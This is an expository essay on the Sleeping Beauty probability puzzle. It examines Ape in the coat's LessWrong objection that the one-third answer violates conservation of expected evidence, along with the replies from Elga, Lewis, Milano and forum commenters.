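# Ape in the coat's conservation-of-expected-evidence objection to the one-third answer in Sleeping Beauty

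## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the rule against predictable changes of mind

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman, Beauty, once or twice depending on a coin toss. Most philosophers who have written on the problem hold that when she wakes, she should think it one third likely that the coin landed Heads. In September 2023 Ape in the coat, a writer on the web forum LessWrong, objected that this answer violates conservation of expected evidence, a theorem of probability theory. Ape in the coat argued that Beauty thought Heads one half likely the night before and has since seen only what she was certain to see, so she has no grounds for changing her estimate.

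In the classic version, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing the whole procedure. The experimenters toss a fair coin. On Heads, they wake her on Monday and let her sleep through Tuesday. On Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel the same to her, and nobody tells her what day it is. Each time she wakes, the experimenters ask for her credence in Heads, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability.

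The puzzle goes back to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and Robert Stalnaker named it. It became a standard problem after Adam Elga (2000) argued for the one-third answer in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Philosophers and others had published about a hundred articles on it by the time Peter Winkler (2017) surveyed the debate for mathematicians in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*.

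Thirders answer 1/3 and halfers answer 1/2. Halfers disagree about what Beauty should think if someone then tells her that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers, who follow the philosopher David Lewis, say she should raise her credence in Heads to 2/3, while double halfers say she should keep it at 1/2. Ackermans (2026) counts thirders as the majority of published positions in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*.

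| Position | Heads, on waking | "It is Monday", on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | disputed | 1/2 |

### Conservation of expected evidence

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, though the theorem is elementary and much older. Take a hypothesis H and a list of things one might observe, E₁ to Eₙ, of which exactly one must occur. Then the prior probability of H equals the average of its possible later values, each weighted by the chance of the observation that leads to it:

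P(H) = P(H|E₁)P(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ)P(Eₙ)

The proof takes two lines.

1. Exactly one Eᵢ occurs, so P(H) = P(H and E₁) + … + P(H and Eₙ).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, each P(H and Eᵢ) equals P(H|Eᵢ)P(Eᵢ).

Suppose a man thinks it 40% likely that his neighbours have gone on holiday. If they have, there is a 90% chance that their car will be missing from the drive; if they haven't, the chance is 30%. Before he looks out of the window, he can work out how what he sees would change his credence. The chance of an empty drive is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, and seeing one would raise his credence to 0.36/0.54, or two thirds. The chance of seeing the car is 0.46, and seeing it would lower his credence to 0.04/0.46, or about 0.09. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. So although he is more likely than not to see an empty drive and become more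 confident, his expected credence after looking is the same as his credence now.

The Eᵢ must form a partition, a set of events of which exactly one must occur. If the list omits one, the sum falls short, and if two overlap, the sum counts some cases twice. This matters for Sleeping Beauty because her Monday and Tuesday awakenings both happen on Tails. On Sunday she gives probability 1 to "they will wake me on Monday" and 1/2 to "they will wake me on Tuesday". Summing over these two events gives (1/2 × 1) + (1 × 1/2) = 1 for Tails, double the correct figure, and 1/2 for Heads. Dividing both by 3/2 so that they add up to 1 gives the thirder's numbers, 2/3 for Tails and 1/3 for Heads.

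This doesn't refute thirders. They can reply that they are using a different pair, "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday", which do exclude each other. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is over whether Beauty is entitled to treat that second pair as a partition.

If an observation was certain all along, the partition has a single member with probability 1, and the formula reduces to P(H) = P(H|E), so the credence doesn't change. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, puts the halfer's objection in this form. By Bayes' theorem, Beauty's credence in Heads given that she wakes is her Sunday credence multiplied by P(Wake|Heads)/P(Wake). Both probabilities are 1, so her credence stays at 1/2. For it to fall to 1/3, the ratio would have to be 2/3, which would mean the experimenters might not wake her at all if the coin landed Heads.

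### Elga's argument for one third

A short argument for one-third counts awakenings. If the experiment is repeated 100 times, Beauty will wake about 150 times, and about 50 of those awakenings will follow Heads. Halfers reply that we should count tosses instead, and about 50 of the 100 tosses land Heads. The frequencies therefore can't decide between the two answers until someone justifies counting by awakening rather than by experiment. Elga mentions them only to introduce the one-third answer, which he defends on other grounds.

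He begins with the three predicaments Beauty might be in when she wakes: H1 (Heads and Monday), T1 (Tails and Monday) and T2 (Tails and Tuesday). T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world and differ only in Beauty's position in it. Philosophers call each of the three a centred possibility, which is a way the world might be together with a position in it. Beauty is in H1 exactly when the coin landed Heads, so her credence in H1 is the answer to the puzzle.

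First, suppose she learned on waking that the coin had landed Tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. These feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both. Elga thinks that even a very weak principle of indifference requires her to split her credence evenly between them. Her credence after learning something should equal her earlier credence conditional on it, so she must already have had P(T1) = P(T2).

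Second, the experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday night to toss it. Elga holds that the timing should make no difference to her credence, and he assumes the later toss. If she now learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads ought to be 1/2, because it is her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land Heads. So P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

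Nearly all objections have targeted the second step. Zhang, drawing on an earlier critique by Marc Burock, objects that moving the toss to Monday night changes what Beauty knows. When she hears "Monday", she also learns that the coin has not yet been tossed, which she never learns in the original set-up. Zhang then moves the toss back to Sunday evening and calculates a credence of 2/3 in Heads given Monday. But the calculation starts by giving H1 a credence of 1/2, which Elga denies. It therefore shows that the Lewisian halfer position is consistent, but gives thirders no reason to change their view.

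### The admission, and the Reflection Principle

After arguing for 1/3, Elga acknowledged that Beauty's credence in heads changes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, and wrote that this change "is not the result of your receiving new information". By new information he meant evidence that rules out a possible world not already ruled out. Waking rules out none, because Beauty wakes in every world in the experiment. He added that one can even suppose she knew in advance exactly what waking would feel like. The drug cannot explain the change either, because she has not yet received it on Monday morning.

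His own explanation was that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday, whether it was 1:01 or 1:02 made no difference to her credence in Heads. When she wakes, her credence in Heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday, so her overall credence must lie between the two. If her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, her overall credence in Heads is 1/3. The arithmetic is correct and describes her new credences well enough, but it doesn't explain why she is entitled to move to them from the old ones.

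Elga saw that this result conflicts with the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. In the form Elga used, someone who is certain that tomorrow she will have credence x in a proposition, with no new information and no cognitive mishap in between, should have credence x in it today. Beauty is certain on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, yet nobody thinks it should be 1/3 on Sunday. Elga kept the one-third answer and treated the case as a new kind of counterexample to Reflection. A footnote credits Ned Hall with pointing out the conflict. Elga, himself a thirder, therefore raised the objection that thirders have Beauty change her mind predictably when the thirder answer first appeared in print.

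How much this conflict should worry a thirder depends on how secure Reflection is. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) writes the principle as Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r, meaning that today's credence in A, supposing tomorrow's will be r, is r. It follows that today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's credence. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to a person's actual future opinions rather than to conditional probabilities.

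In that general form the principle is false. A man eating spaghetti knows that he will one day have forgotten this dinner and will then think there is a 10% chance that he ate spaghetti, but he has no reason to think so while he is eating it. Briggs shows that a qualified version follows from the probability axioms for someone who is certain that she will update by conditionalization on true evidence. Updating by conditionalization means that when she learns E, she adopts the credences she previously had given E. The derivation also assumes that the things she might learn form a partition.

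No one's credences can falsify a theorem, so the precise objection to thirders is that Beauty's 1/3 does not come from conditionalizing her Sunday credences on any member of a partition of what she might observe. Elga and Ape in the coat agree on this but draw different conclusions. Elga treated it as a discovery about rational belief. In a February 2024 post, *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Ape in the coat quotes Elga's admission at length and treats it as a sign that something in the model is wrong.

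Winkler sides with Elga and argues that Reflection fails even in ordinary circumstances, without any drug. Fred lives in a town that sounds a siren at 7:00 a.m. when snow closes the school. He wakes well before seven, has no clock, and thinks the probability of a snow day is 1/2. As the silence continues, he grows more inclined to think that seven has passed without a siren, and by 6:59 his estimate has fallen to perhaps 1/3. He could have predicted this when he woke, but he can't tell when it is 6:59. At a moment he can recognise, such as when there is enough light to see his dresser, the expected value of his estimate is still 1/2. Winkler thinks Beauty's situation on Monday is like Fred's at 6:59.

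I think the parallel is good up to a point. On some mornings Fred hears the siren and his estimate jumps to 1, and those mornings balance the silent ones. But Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3 every time anyone asks her, in every run of the experiment. Only Tuesday after Heads could balance her wakings, and she is asleep then. If we give that moment a weight of 1/4 and a credence in Heads of 1, the average returns to 1/2, since (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2. The four-cell model, which many later thirders prefer to Elga's, relies on this calculation. Ape in the coat denies that Beauty may count a moment she could never observe.

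Thirders have not agreed on how to defend their answer. Winkler lists several besides Elga who concede that Beauty learns nothing but hold that her credence changes anyway. Winkler also lists a second group, larger in recent years, who argue that being awake at a moment when one might have been asleep is real information. In *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, Hawley (2010) uses "inertia" for the principle that credences should stay the same when one neither gains nor loses relevant evidence and one's faculties are in order. He finds that few thirders reject it. They can even use it to argue that, since Beauty's credence ought to change, she must have learned something. As Hawley points out, they must still explain how what she learned bears on the coin, and in 2010 no such explanation had won wide acceptance.

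### Lewis's reply and what it costs

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga*. He held that only new relevant evidence can change a credence and that waking gives Beauty none, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. He accepted Elga's first step, so T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and conditionalizing raises her credence in Heads to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

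Once Beauty hears that it is Monday, she is supposed to be twice as confident of Heads as of Tails, even though she knows that the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. Lewis admitted that this was surprising. In a passage that Ape in the coat quotes, he compared Beauty to someone with access to a reliable prophet, who may rightly set known chances aside because she has news from the future. Beauty's news about the future is "that she is not now in it". I find this hard to accept. Every run of the experiment contains a Monday, and the coin lands Heads in about half of the runs. A Beauty with credence 2/3 in Heads would regard $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $3 on Heads. If she bought one each Monday after hearing the day, then over 100 runs she would pay $200 and collect about $150.

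Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, describes the usual view that thirders must drop or modify conditionalization and Reflection, while halfers must drop or modify the Principal Principle, the rule that one's credence in an event should match its known chance.

Double halfers hope to avoid the 2/3, and Ape in the coat sides with them, holding that 1/2 is right both before and after the news that it is Monday. Conservation of expected evidence makes trouble for them too, however. Suppose the experimenters are about to tell Beauty the day. If she hears "Monday" her credence in Heads will be 1/2, and if she hears "Tuesday" it will be 0. The average is half her credence that it is Monday, and this equals 1/2 only if she is already sure that it is Monday. (The Lewisian numbers pass the same test: 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.)

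Hawley accepts the consequence and holds that Beauty should be certain at every waking that it is Monday, even though this makes her wrong on Tuesday if the coin landed Tails. Nick Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, defends a "hybrid" model and argues that it only appears to violate conditionalization. A double halfer can also deny that "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" form a partition. Anyone who wants to use the theorem against thirders and remain a double halfer needs a response of this kind.

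Bostrom also named the two general rules that people now attach to these answers, and Milan Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* sets out both. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were a random member of the observers who exist, within some class of observers relevantly like oneself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one treats one's own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. With wakings in place of observers, SSA leaves Heads and Tails at 1/2 each and divides the Tails half between two wakings, which gives Lewis's numbers. Adding SIA doubles the weight of Tails, because Tails has twice the wakings, and gives Elga's. (Bostrom meant SIA as a supplement to SSA; the LessWrong entry *Self-Indication Assumption* uses the name for the two together.) Both rules have Beauty treat her present waking as if someone had picked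 it at random. Ape in the coat objects that the experimenters toss a coin and then carry out every waking the result calls for, so nobody picks one.

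## The 2023 posts: blue jackets, created people and random sampling

Ape in the coat developed this complaint in a series of LessWrong posts that began in the summer of 2023. The first, *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, compares two ways of counting Heads. He wrote a short program that simulates the coin toss and lists Beauty's wakings, and ran it 100,000 times. The share of Heads was 0.332 when the program recorded the coin at every waking and 0.502 when it made one record per experiment.

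He accepts the first number as a count of wakings. If a thirder means only this by a credence of 1/3, then thirders and halfers use different definitions and can translate between them. He rejects the stronger claim that waking gives Beauty evidence about how the coin landed this time. He compares her case with the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which a contestant who switches doors wins two games in three, matching her credence of 2/3 that switching wins. But a Beauty who guesses Tails at every waking is right in only half of the experiments, no better than someone who never took part.

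In a "motte and bailey" argument, someone makes a bold claim (the bailey) and retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged. Ape in the coat thinks that thirders switch between two such claims without noticing. As a test, he supposes that the coin really did land Tails two times in three and that we also counted by waking. Heads would then account for (1/3)/(1/3 + 2 × 2/3) = 1/5 of wakings, and his simulation gives 0.196. Anyone who held both claims at once should answer one fifth. The arithmetic is right, but the objection only applies to a thirder who weights by wakings twice.

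In the comments, one reader replied that nobody thinks an outsider's probability should differ from 1/2. On this view, the two sides disagree only about whether a subjective probability belongs to "this awakening" or "this experiment". Another reader asked why a credence of 2/3 in Tails should mean that Beauty can guess Tails correctly in two thirds of experiments. Ape in the coat answered that if Beauty gets evidence in every experiment that rightly moves her to 2/3, then two thirds of experiments must land Tails. He also reworded the claim he was attacking to be about the probability "in this experiment, not just on average awakening".

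His answer restates conservation of expected evidence in terms of frequencies, and it works if each run of the experiment supplies one piece of evidence. A thirder will say that a Tails run supplies two, because Beauty wakes twice. The second post (3 September 2023) is about whether she may treat her current waking as drawn at random from all the wakings.

### Jackets and created people

It starts with a case in which everyone should update. There are two people, and someone tosses a fair coin. On Heads, one of the two, chosen at random, gets a blue jacket. On Tails, both do. You look down and see that you are wearing one. The chance of that was 1/2 on Heads and 1 on Tails, so

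P(Heads | jacket) = (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Over 400 runs, each of the two people has a jacket in about 100 of the 200 Heads runs and in all 200 Tails runs. If one of them guesses Tails whenever she has a jacket, she is right 200 times out of 300. In the remaining 100 runs she has no jacket and can be certain of Heads, which brings her average credence in Heads back to 1/2.

In the incubator version, the experimenters create one person in Room 1 on Heads, and two people, one in each of two rooms, on Tails. Nobody loses any memories. Ape in the coat says that existing is different from wearing the blue jacket, even though Tails produces twice as many people. Some runs of the jacket experiment leave you without a jacket, but in no run of the incubator do you find that you don't exist. With N counting runs, he writes this as N(All) > N(BlueJacket) but N(All) = N(Exists). An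 observation can change your credence about the coin only if some runs lack it, and only if it is missing at different rates on Heads and Tails. A newly created person is, in his words, "a sample of one", and should therefore keep a credence of 1/2 in Heads.

Conservation of expected evidence connects an earlier credence with later ones, but a person whom the incubator has just created has no earlier credence to keep. Her 1/2 has to come directly from the fairness of the coin. A follower of SIA (the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers) denies that this is the right starting point for someone who knows that she exists. The theorem therefore constrains credences less in the incubator case than in the classic version, where Beauty already has a credence on Sunday.

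Ape in the coat next considers death in the assassination case, which again involves two people. On Heads, a killer murders one of them at random. A survivor should lower her credence in Heads to 1/3, as if she had found a jacket. But nobody can observe her own death, so the update seems to break a rule about what one might have observed. He considers adding conditions about consciousness to the rule but decides that they make it look artificial. He settles on a count of people, in which fewer survive than were created.

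This counts people instead of runs. Over 400 runs there are 800 people, of whom 600 survive. Of those survivors, 200 are in Heads runs, which gives the right answer of 1/3. But every run has at least one survivor, so counting runs with a survivor would show no evidence. To apply the test by runs, one must pick a particular person and ask how often *she* survives. The same is true of the jacket case, since somebody wears a jacket in every run.

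In the fixed-jacket experiment, you get a blue jacket however the coin lands, so getting one leaves your credence in Heads at 1/2. Ape in the coat likens this to Beauty's learning that it is Monday, because she wakes on Monday in every run. In "Bargain Sleeping Beauty", a random selection decides whether you wake, and you are half as likely to wake on Heads as on Tails. Waking is therefore evidence for Tails, and the correct credence in Heads is 1/3.

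He concludes that one should update on an observation only if the process that produced it involved random sampling. SSA and SIA are assumptions that suit some experiments but not others. The Doomsday Argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably not last long, assumes that we were drawn at random from all humans past and future. "Grabby Aliens", a model that uses how early humanity appeared to infer facts about expanding alien civilisations, assumes a draw from all possible civilisations. Thirding assumes a draw from all possible awakenings, and he thinks none of these draws took place.

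A comment under *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?*, another LessWrong post, makes the same argument and describes an experiment in which the thirder's assumption would be true. A generator produces 0, 1 or 2. On 0, the experimenters set the coin to Heads and wake Beauty on Monday; on 1, they set it to Tails and wake her on Monday; on 2, they set it to Tails and wake her on Tuesday. If the three numbers are equally likely, 1/3 is the right answer when she wakes, but it is also the right answer on Sunday, because the coin shows Heads only a third of the time. Thirders hold that Beauty should say 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 afterwards, so this can't be what they are assuming. The Bargain case represents their view more accurately because it uses a fair coin.

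In the September post, Ape in the coat gives thirding one clause in his list of errors and says very little else about the classic problem. His detailed argument is about the incubator version. Yet he had insisted in the first post that the two versions differ, because Tails gives one person two wakings in the classic version and creates two separate people in the incubator version. He can still apply his test briefly to the classic version, since Beauty wakes in every run, but a thirder will count days instead and point to the Tuesday she sleeps through. Ape in the coat grants that a model should sometimes include the times when Beauty is asleep, but excludes them when the question is what she should guess on waking. He didn't explain his reasons at length until 2024.

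### What counts as a sample, and who "you" are

One commenter doubted that the charge against thirders had any content. The commenter wrote that conservation of expected evidence is trivial and holds wherever someone has defined a probability space, meaning a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. If a verbal argument appears to break the theorem, one should check whether it has such a space behind it. The commenter also could not see what would make a sampling assumption "wrong" unless some outside process does the sampling and keeps score, as a prediction market might.

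Ape in the coat agreed that a probability space is needed and admitted that "random" remains somewhat ambiguous. Under his working definition, which is causal, a process samples at random if it picks a random member of a set, but not if it was always going to pick the same one. He thought that basing probability on scoring or decisions was backwards, like explaining Boolean algebra in terms of computers. He added that mathematics can be used to show that a model is incoherent, but not whether a coherent model applies to a given problem.

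That last concession weakens his objection, because any coherent model a thirder writes down obeys the theorem. He has to argue instead that the model misdescribes the experiment, which he can't prove by citing the theorem. Such models exist. In *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, Barlow (2025) sets up problems of this kind on a probability space that satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard axioms of probability, to compare the main approaches precisely. Barlow also remarks that the textbook model of a random experiment arguably presupposes an observer who exists before the experiment begins. Beauty is such an observer on Sunday, but a person created by the incubator is not.

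The causal definition gives odd results for people who don't exist beforehand. In another exchange, Ape in the coat gave two examples. In the first, you fall asleep in Room 1, and on Tails surgeons divide your brain, regrow the missing half of each part, and place the two resulting people in two rooms at random. In the second, there are two embryos. On Heads the incubator grows one of them, chosen at random, and that person sleeps in Room 1. On Tails it grows both, and they sleep in separate rooms.

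By his test, you learn nothing from waking up in the surgery case, so your credence in Heads should be 1/2. In the embryo case, your embryo might not have been chosen, so waking is evidence and your credence should be 1/3. The other person in the exchange thought both cases were equivalent to the ordinary incubator and wasn't sure the difference between them should change the credence. It is strange for the answer to depend on this difference, because someone who wakes in an incubator experiment would have to ask whether, if the coin landed Heads, there was a second embryo that never grew into anyone.

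The longest dispute was with dadadarren, who agreed with Ape in the coat about sampling. *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (dadadarren, 2022) had already rejected treating oneself as a random draw, and dadadarren did not want to defend SSA or SIA. dadadarren objected that Ape in the coat kept reasoning about what "you" might have observed without defining who "you" are. In dadadarren's modified blue-jacket case, the experimenters draw no lots on Heads. They create one person in a blue jacket and later create a second person without one. dadadarren asked whether seeing your blue jacket would still be evidence for Tails.

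Ape in the coat said that it is, as long as you were not guaranteed to be the first person. dadadarren answered that this treats you as a random sample although nobody sampled anything, which is the mistake Ape in the coat attributes to thirders. Ape in the coat replied that what "you" refers to depends on whether the experiment involves random sampling, and that this one does.

His replies are circular. To tell whether the jacket came from a random sample, we have to know whether you could have been the person without it, which depends on whether there was a random sample. In the altered case, if the coin lands Heads, the only thing left to chance is which of the two people you are. If not knowing that is enough to count as sampling, a thirder can ask why Beauty's not knowing which waking this is shouldn't also be enough.

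### The room in the code

The incubator calculations in the first post run into the same difficulty. Suppose a created person learns from a sign that she is in Room 1. Being in Room 1 was certain on Heads and had a chance of 1/2 on Tails, so Ape in the coat raises her credence in Heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. His simulation gives 0.669. For the classic version, he simulated a Beauty who knows that it is Monday and got 0.4996. He is thus a double halfer about the classic version, but his incubator numbers match a Lewisian halfer's.

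A thirder gives the created person a starting credence of 1/3, which rises to (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2 on learning "Room 1". Both this update and Ape in the coat's obey conservation of expected evidence. Both credences fall to 0 on learning "Room 2", so the expected credence is the probability of Room 1 times the credence after learning "Room 1". For Ape in the coat this is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and for the thirder it is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which match their starting credences. The theorem therefore doesn't favor either answer here, and his case depends on the simulation.

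But on Tails his program tosses a second coin to decide which room is "my room". In the comments on *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, dadadarren pointed out that this builds SSA into the code. A thirder would begin with four equally likely combinations of coin and room, then rule out Heads with Room 2 because her room is occupied. Ape in the coat insisted that he had simulated the experiment as stated. Another commenter objected that on Tails both rooms are occupied and nothing in the experiment picks one of them. The table gives the expected numbers over 400 runs.

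| What one counts | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Share of Heads | Share of Heads in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone created | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| One "me" per run | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The critics are right about the code, because the experimenters make one random choice and the program makes two. Ape in the coat has therefore added the kind of sampling step he faults thirders for. He later posted a more explicit version that also records the other person's guesses. It reproduces both ways of counting, but it still has to label one of the two people "you".

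Another example from dadadarren shows that following one person need not lead to his numbers by that route. Each night someone tosses a coin and, on Tails, splits you into two people who both remember your past. You take part again the next night, and so on. dadadarren says that you will remember about as many Heads as Tails, so counting experiences doesn't have to favour thirders. This is true if we follow one line of descent, chosen without regard to the results. But if each copy has its own coin and we question everyone alive after many nights, a typical person will remember Tails on about two thirds of the nights, because every Tails doubled the number of people who remember it. The two ways of counting again give different frequencies, each correct for the people it counts.

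Ape in the coat made the tension plainer in November 2023 by adding a visitor to the incubator. The visitor enters one of the two rooms at random. If someone is there, the visitor should lower the credence in Heads to 1/3, since one room would be empty on Heads. If the visitor then learns that this is Room 1, the credence returns to 1/2, because Room 1 always has an occupant. The occupant, by Ape in the coat's rules, starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 on learning the same thing. The two can therefore share everything they know and still disagree about Heads.

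He holds that both are right because they have different possible outcomes. On Tails the visitor is sure to meet somebody, while each particular person has only a 50% chance of a visit. But in 400 runs there will be about 200 meetings in Room 1, half of them after Heads. Each meeting has one visitor and one occupant, and the occupant is always supposed to have a credence of 2/3 in Heads. To get that frequency, one must follow a single designated person in each run and leave out the Tails meetings when the other person is in Room 1.

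In the classic version, he thinks a credence of 2/3 in Heads on Monday would amount to "psychic powers", since the experimenters might not have tossed the coin yet. He says this can't happen in the incubator, where the toss has to come before the first person exists. A commenter replied that the experiment could easily be changed so that the person in Room 2 arrives later. Suppose the experimenters create someone in Room 1, tell her where she is, and only then toss the coin to decide whether to create another person. If his view of the jacket case applies here, she was not bound to be first, so learning that she is in Room 1 is evidence, and she should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land Heads before anyone has tossed it. He could avoid this by saying that she was bound to be first, but he would then have to explain why tossing the coin later changes who she might have been.

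## The 2024 posts: the charge against the classic problem, and the replies

In early 2024 Ape in the coat turned from cases involving created people to the classic problem, where Beauty has a credence on Sunday that the theorem can constrain. In *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* he presents thirders with a dilemma. If Beauty learns nothing when she wakes, a credence of 1/3 in Heads means the coin was never fair. If she learns something, she is updating on an event she was sure would happen.

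Elga's model has three cells, H1, T1 and T2, each with probability 1/3. Heads therefore has probability 1/3 before anyone conditions on anything, and Ape in the coat thinks this can't be true in any model of a fair coin. He says the model instead fits the experiment with the three-number generator, which he calls the No-Coin-Toss problem. In that experiment, 1/3 is already the right answer on Sunday.

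A commenter suggested that Elga's model might allow for the coin's fairness in some other way. Ape in the coat replied that believing this takes "quite some suspension of disbelief". But Elga offered the three numbers as Beauty's credences after waking. Someone who has just seen her blue jacket also gives Heads 1/3, even though her coin is fair. Elga's model represents the fairness as a credence of 1/2 in Heads given that it is Monday. Elga admitted that he lacked a way to get from Sunday's credence to the new one, and thirders hope to find it in the four-cell model.

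The post treats Lewis the same way. His numbers fit a "Single-Awakening problem", in which Tails leads to only one waking, equally likely to be on Monday or Tuesday. Being told that it is Monday would then be good evidence for Heads.

### Waking as evidence

The four-cell model gives a probability of 1/4 to each combination of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she rules out Heads-Tuesday, which leaves three equally likely cells and a probability of 1/3 for Heads. Ape in the coat objects that this Beauty "is always a bit surprised to be awakened", although she wakes in every run and knew that she would. He calls this an obvious violation of conservation of expected evidence. In his view, the model describes an outside observer who works at the laboratory for one day without knowing which day of the experiment it is. The observer sometimes finds Beauty asleep, so finding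 her awake is evidence.

He also argues that this reasoning by elimination gives the wrong answer in the Single-Awakening problem. The coin is fair and both days take place there too, so the same four cells seem to apply, yet the right credence in Heads on waking is 1/2. A commenter redid the calculation to include the chance that Beauty is asleep on a given day after Tails. The two Heads cells keep their 1/4, and each Tails cell splits into 1/8 awake and 1/8 asleep. Beauty is awake with probability 1/4 (Heads) + 1/8 + 1/8 (Tails) = 1/2, and half of that is Heads, so the thirder's method gives the correct answer. Ape in the coat replied that the commenter had solved the observer's version of the problem, but he accepted the calculation.

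He also objects that waking can't be twice as likely on Tails as on Heads, because Beauty is certain to wake on Heads and the probability on Tails would have to be 2. This is right if the event is "Beauty wakes at some point in the experiment". But the objection fails if the event is "Beauty is awake today" and today might be either day, because the probabilities are then 1/2 on Heads and 1 on Tails.

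Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, works out the second reading in general. Let α be the probability that it is Monday, given Heads. Then

P(awake) = (1/2 × α) + (1/2 × 1) = (1 + α)/2

P(Heads | awake) = α/(1 + α)

Thirders set α at 1/2, which gives P(awake) = 3/4 and P(Heads | awake) = 1/3. The remaining 1/4 belongs to Heads-Tuesday, when Beauty is asleep and Heads is certain. The weighted average is therefore 1/2, and conservation of expected evidence holds. If α is 1, as Lewis would have it, Beauty is certain to be awake and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. The average is α/2 + (1 − α)/2 = 1/2 for any α, so the theorem doesn't determine how much weight Heads-Tuesday should have, which is where thirders and halfers differ.

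Milano sets α at 1/2 by a principle of indifference between the two days, and admits that such principles are controversial. She asks us to treat the day Beauty observes "as if it had been selected through some sort of randomising mechanism". Ape in the coat has objected to this assumption since 2023. But α = 1 also has a drawback. Milano points out that Beauty must then be certain that she is awake, supposing it is Tuesday, although the experimenters wake her on Tuesday only if the coin lands Tails. A Lewisian can reply that when Beauty wonders whether it is Tuesday, she considers only Tuesdays on which she is awake.

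### A day that Beauty can never observe

Milano calls Heads-Tuesday a "blind" state because Beauty can never learn that she is in it. To show that such states can have positive probability, she describes a traveller who buys insurance because they give some probability to dying in a plane crash, though nobody can learn of their own death. Milano adds that a model can include a blind state and still give it probability zero, which leads to Lewis's answer.

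Ape in the coat replied that planes occasionally crash, so the traveller can expect a crash, whereas Beauty never wakes on Heads-Tuesday, so she can't expect to. As stated, this reply doesn't separate the two cases. On Sunday, Beauty can still expect to sleep through Tuesday, which she does in half of all runs. Likewise, the traveller can expect to die but not to observe it.

His older test, which counts runs, gives him a better answer. A traveller who dies in the crash can't think about it afterwards, so only some runs have a surviving traveller, whereas Beauty wakes in every run. A thirder will again count days instead of runs. The plane crash therefore shows that a blind state can have positive probability, but not that days are the right thing to count.

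In the comments on the next post, Malentropic Gizmo tried another example, "Forgetful Brandon". Adam tosses a coin where Brandon can't see it. If it lands Heads, Adam shouts "YAY!" half the time, and if it lands Tails, he says nothing. Brandon updates when he hears a shout, but forgets to when he hears none. After silence, his credence in Heads should be (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, whether or not he works it out. Every update Brandon actually makes is towards Heads, but the correct probabilities don't violate conservation. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that Beauty does no calculation while she is asleep.

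The numbers match the four-cell model, with a shout in place of Heads-Tuesday and silence in place of waking. Ape in the coat answered that Brandon's behaviour is irrational because he ignores the silence, and that even Brandon doesn't update in the same direction in every run. The cases do differ on the second point, since a quarter of Brandon's runs contain a shout and no silence, whereas every run in which Beauty sleeps through Tuesday also includes a Monday waking.

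### What Beauty foresees on Sunday

The four-cell calculation may be sound, but Beauty still knows on Sunday that she will say 1/3 whenever anyone asks. Milano's explanation is that on Sunday Beauty is certain she will be awake *on Monday*, but when Monday comes, she learns only that she is awake *today*. If she learned both that she was awake and that it was Monday, her credence in Heads would be 1/2, just as it was on Sunday.

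On this account, Beauty's uncertainty about the day is new. She knew it was Sunday when she went to sleep, but now she can't tell Monday from Tuesday. This matters because she wakes on Tuesday only if the coin landed Tails. Milano draws on earlier work showing that Reflection need not hold at a moment the person can't recognise when it arrives, if recognising it would change her credence. Winkler's Fred, listening for the siren at 6:59, is in that position. The condition also covers Lewisian halfers, who would raise their credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3 on hearing that it was Monday.

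This makes the predictable change less strange, since telling Beauty the day undoes it. But it leaves a gap, because during the experiment Beauty never holds the four-cell probabilities that the theorem relates to her waking credences. On Sunday she knows it is neither Monday nor Tuesday, and by the time she is unsure of the day, she has already ruled out Heads-Tuesday.

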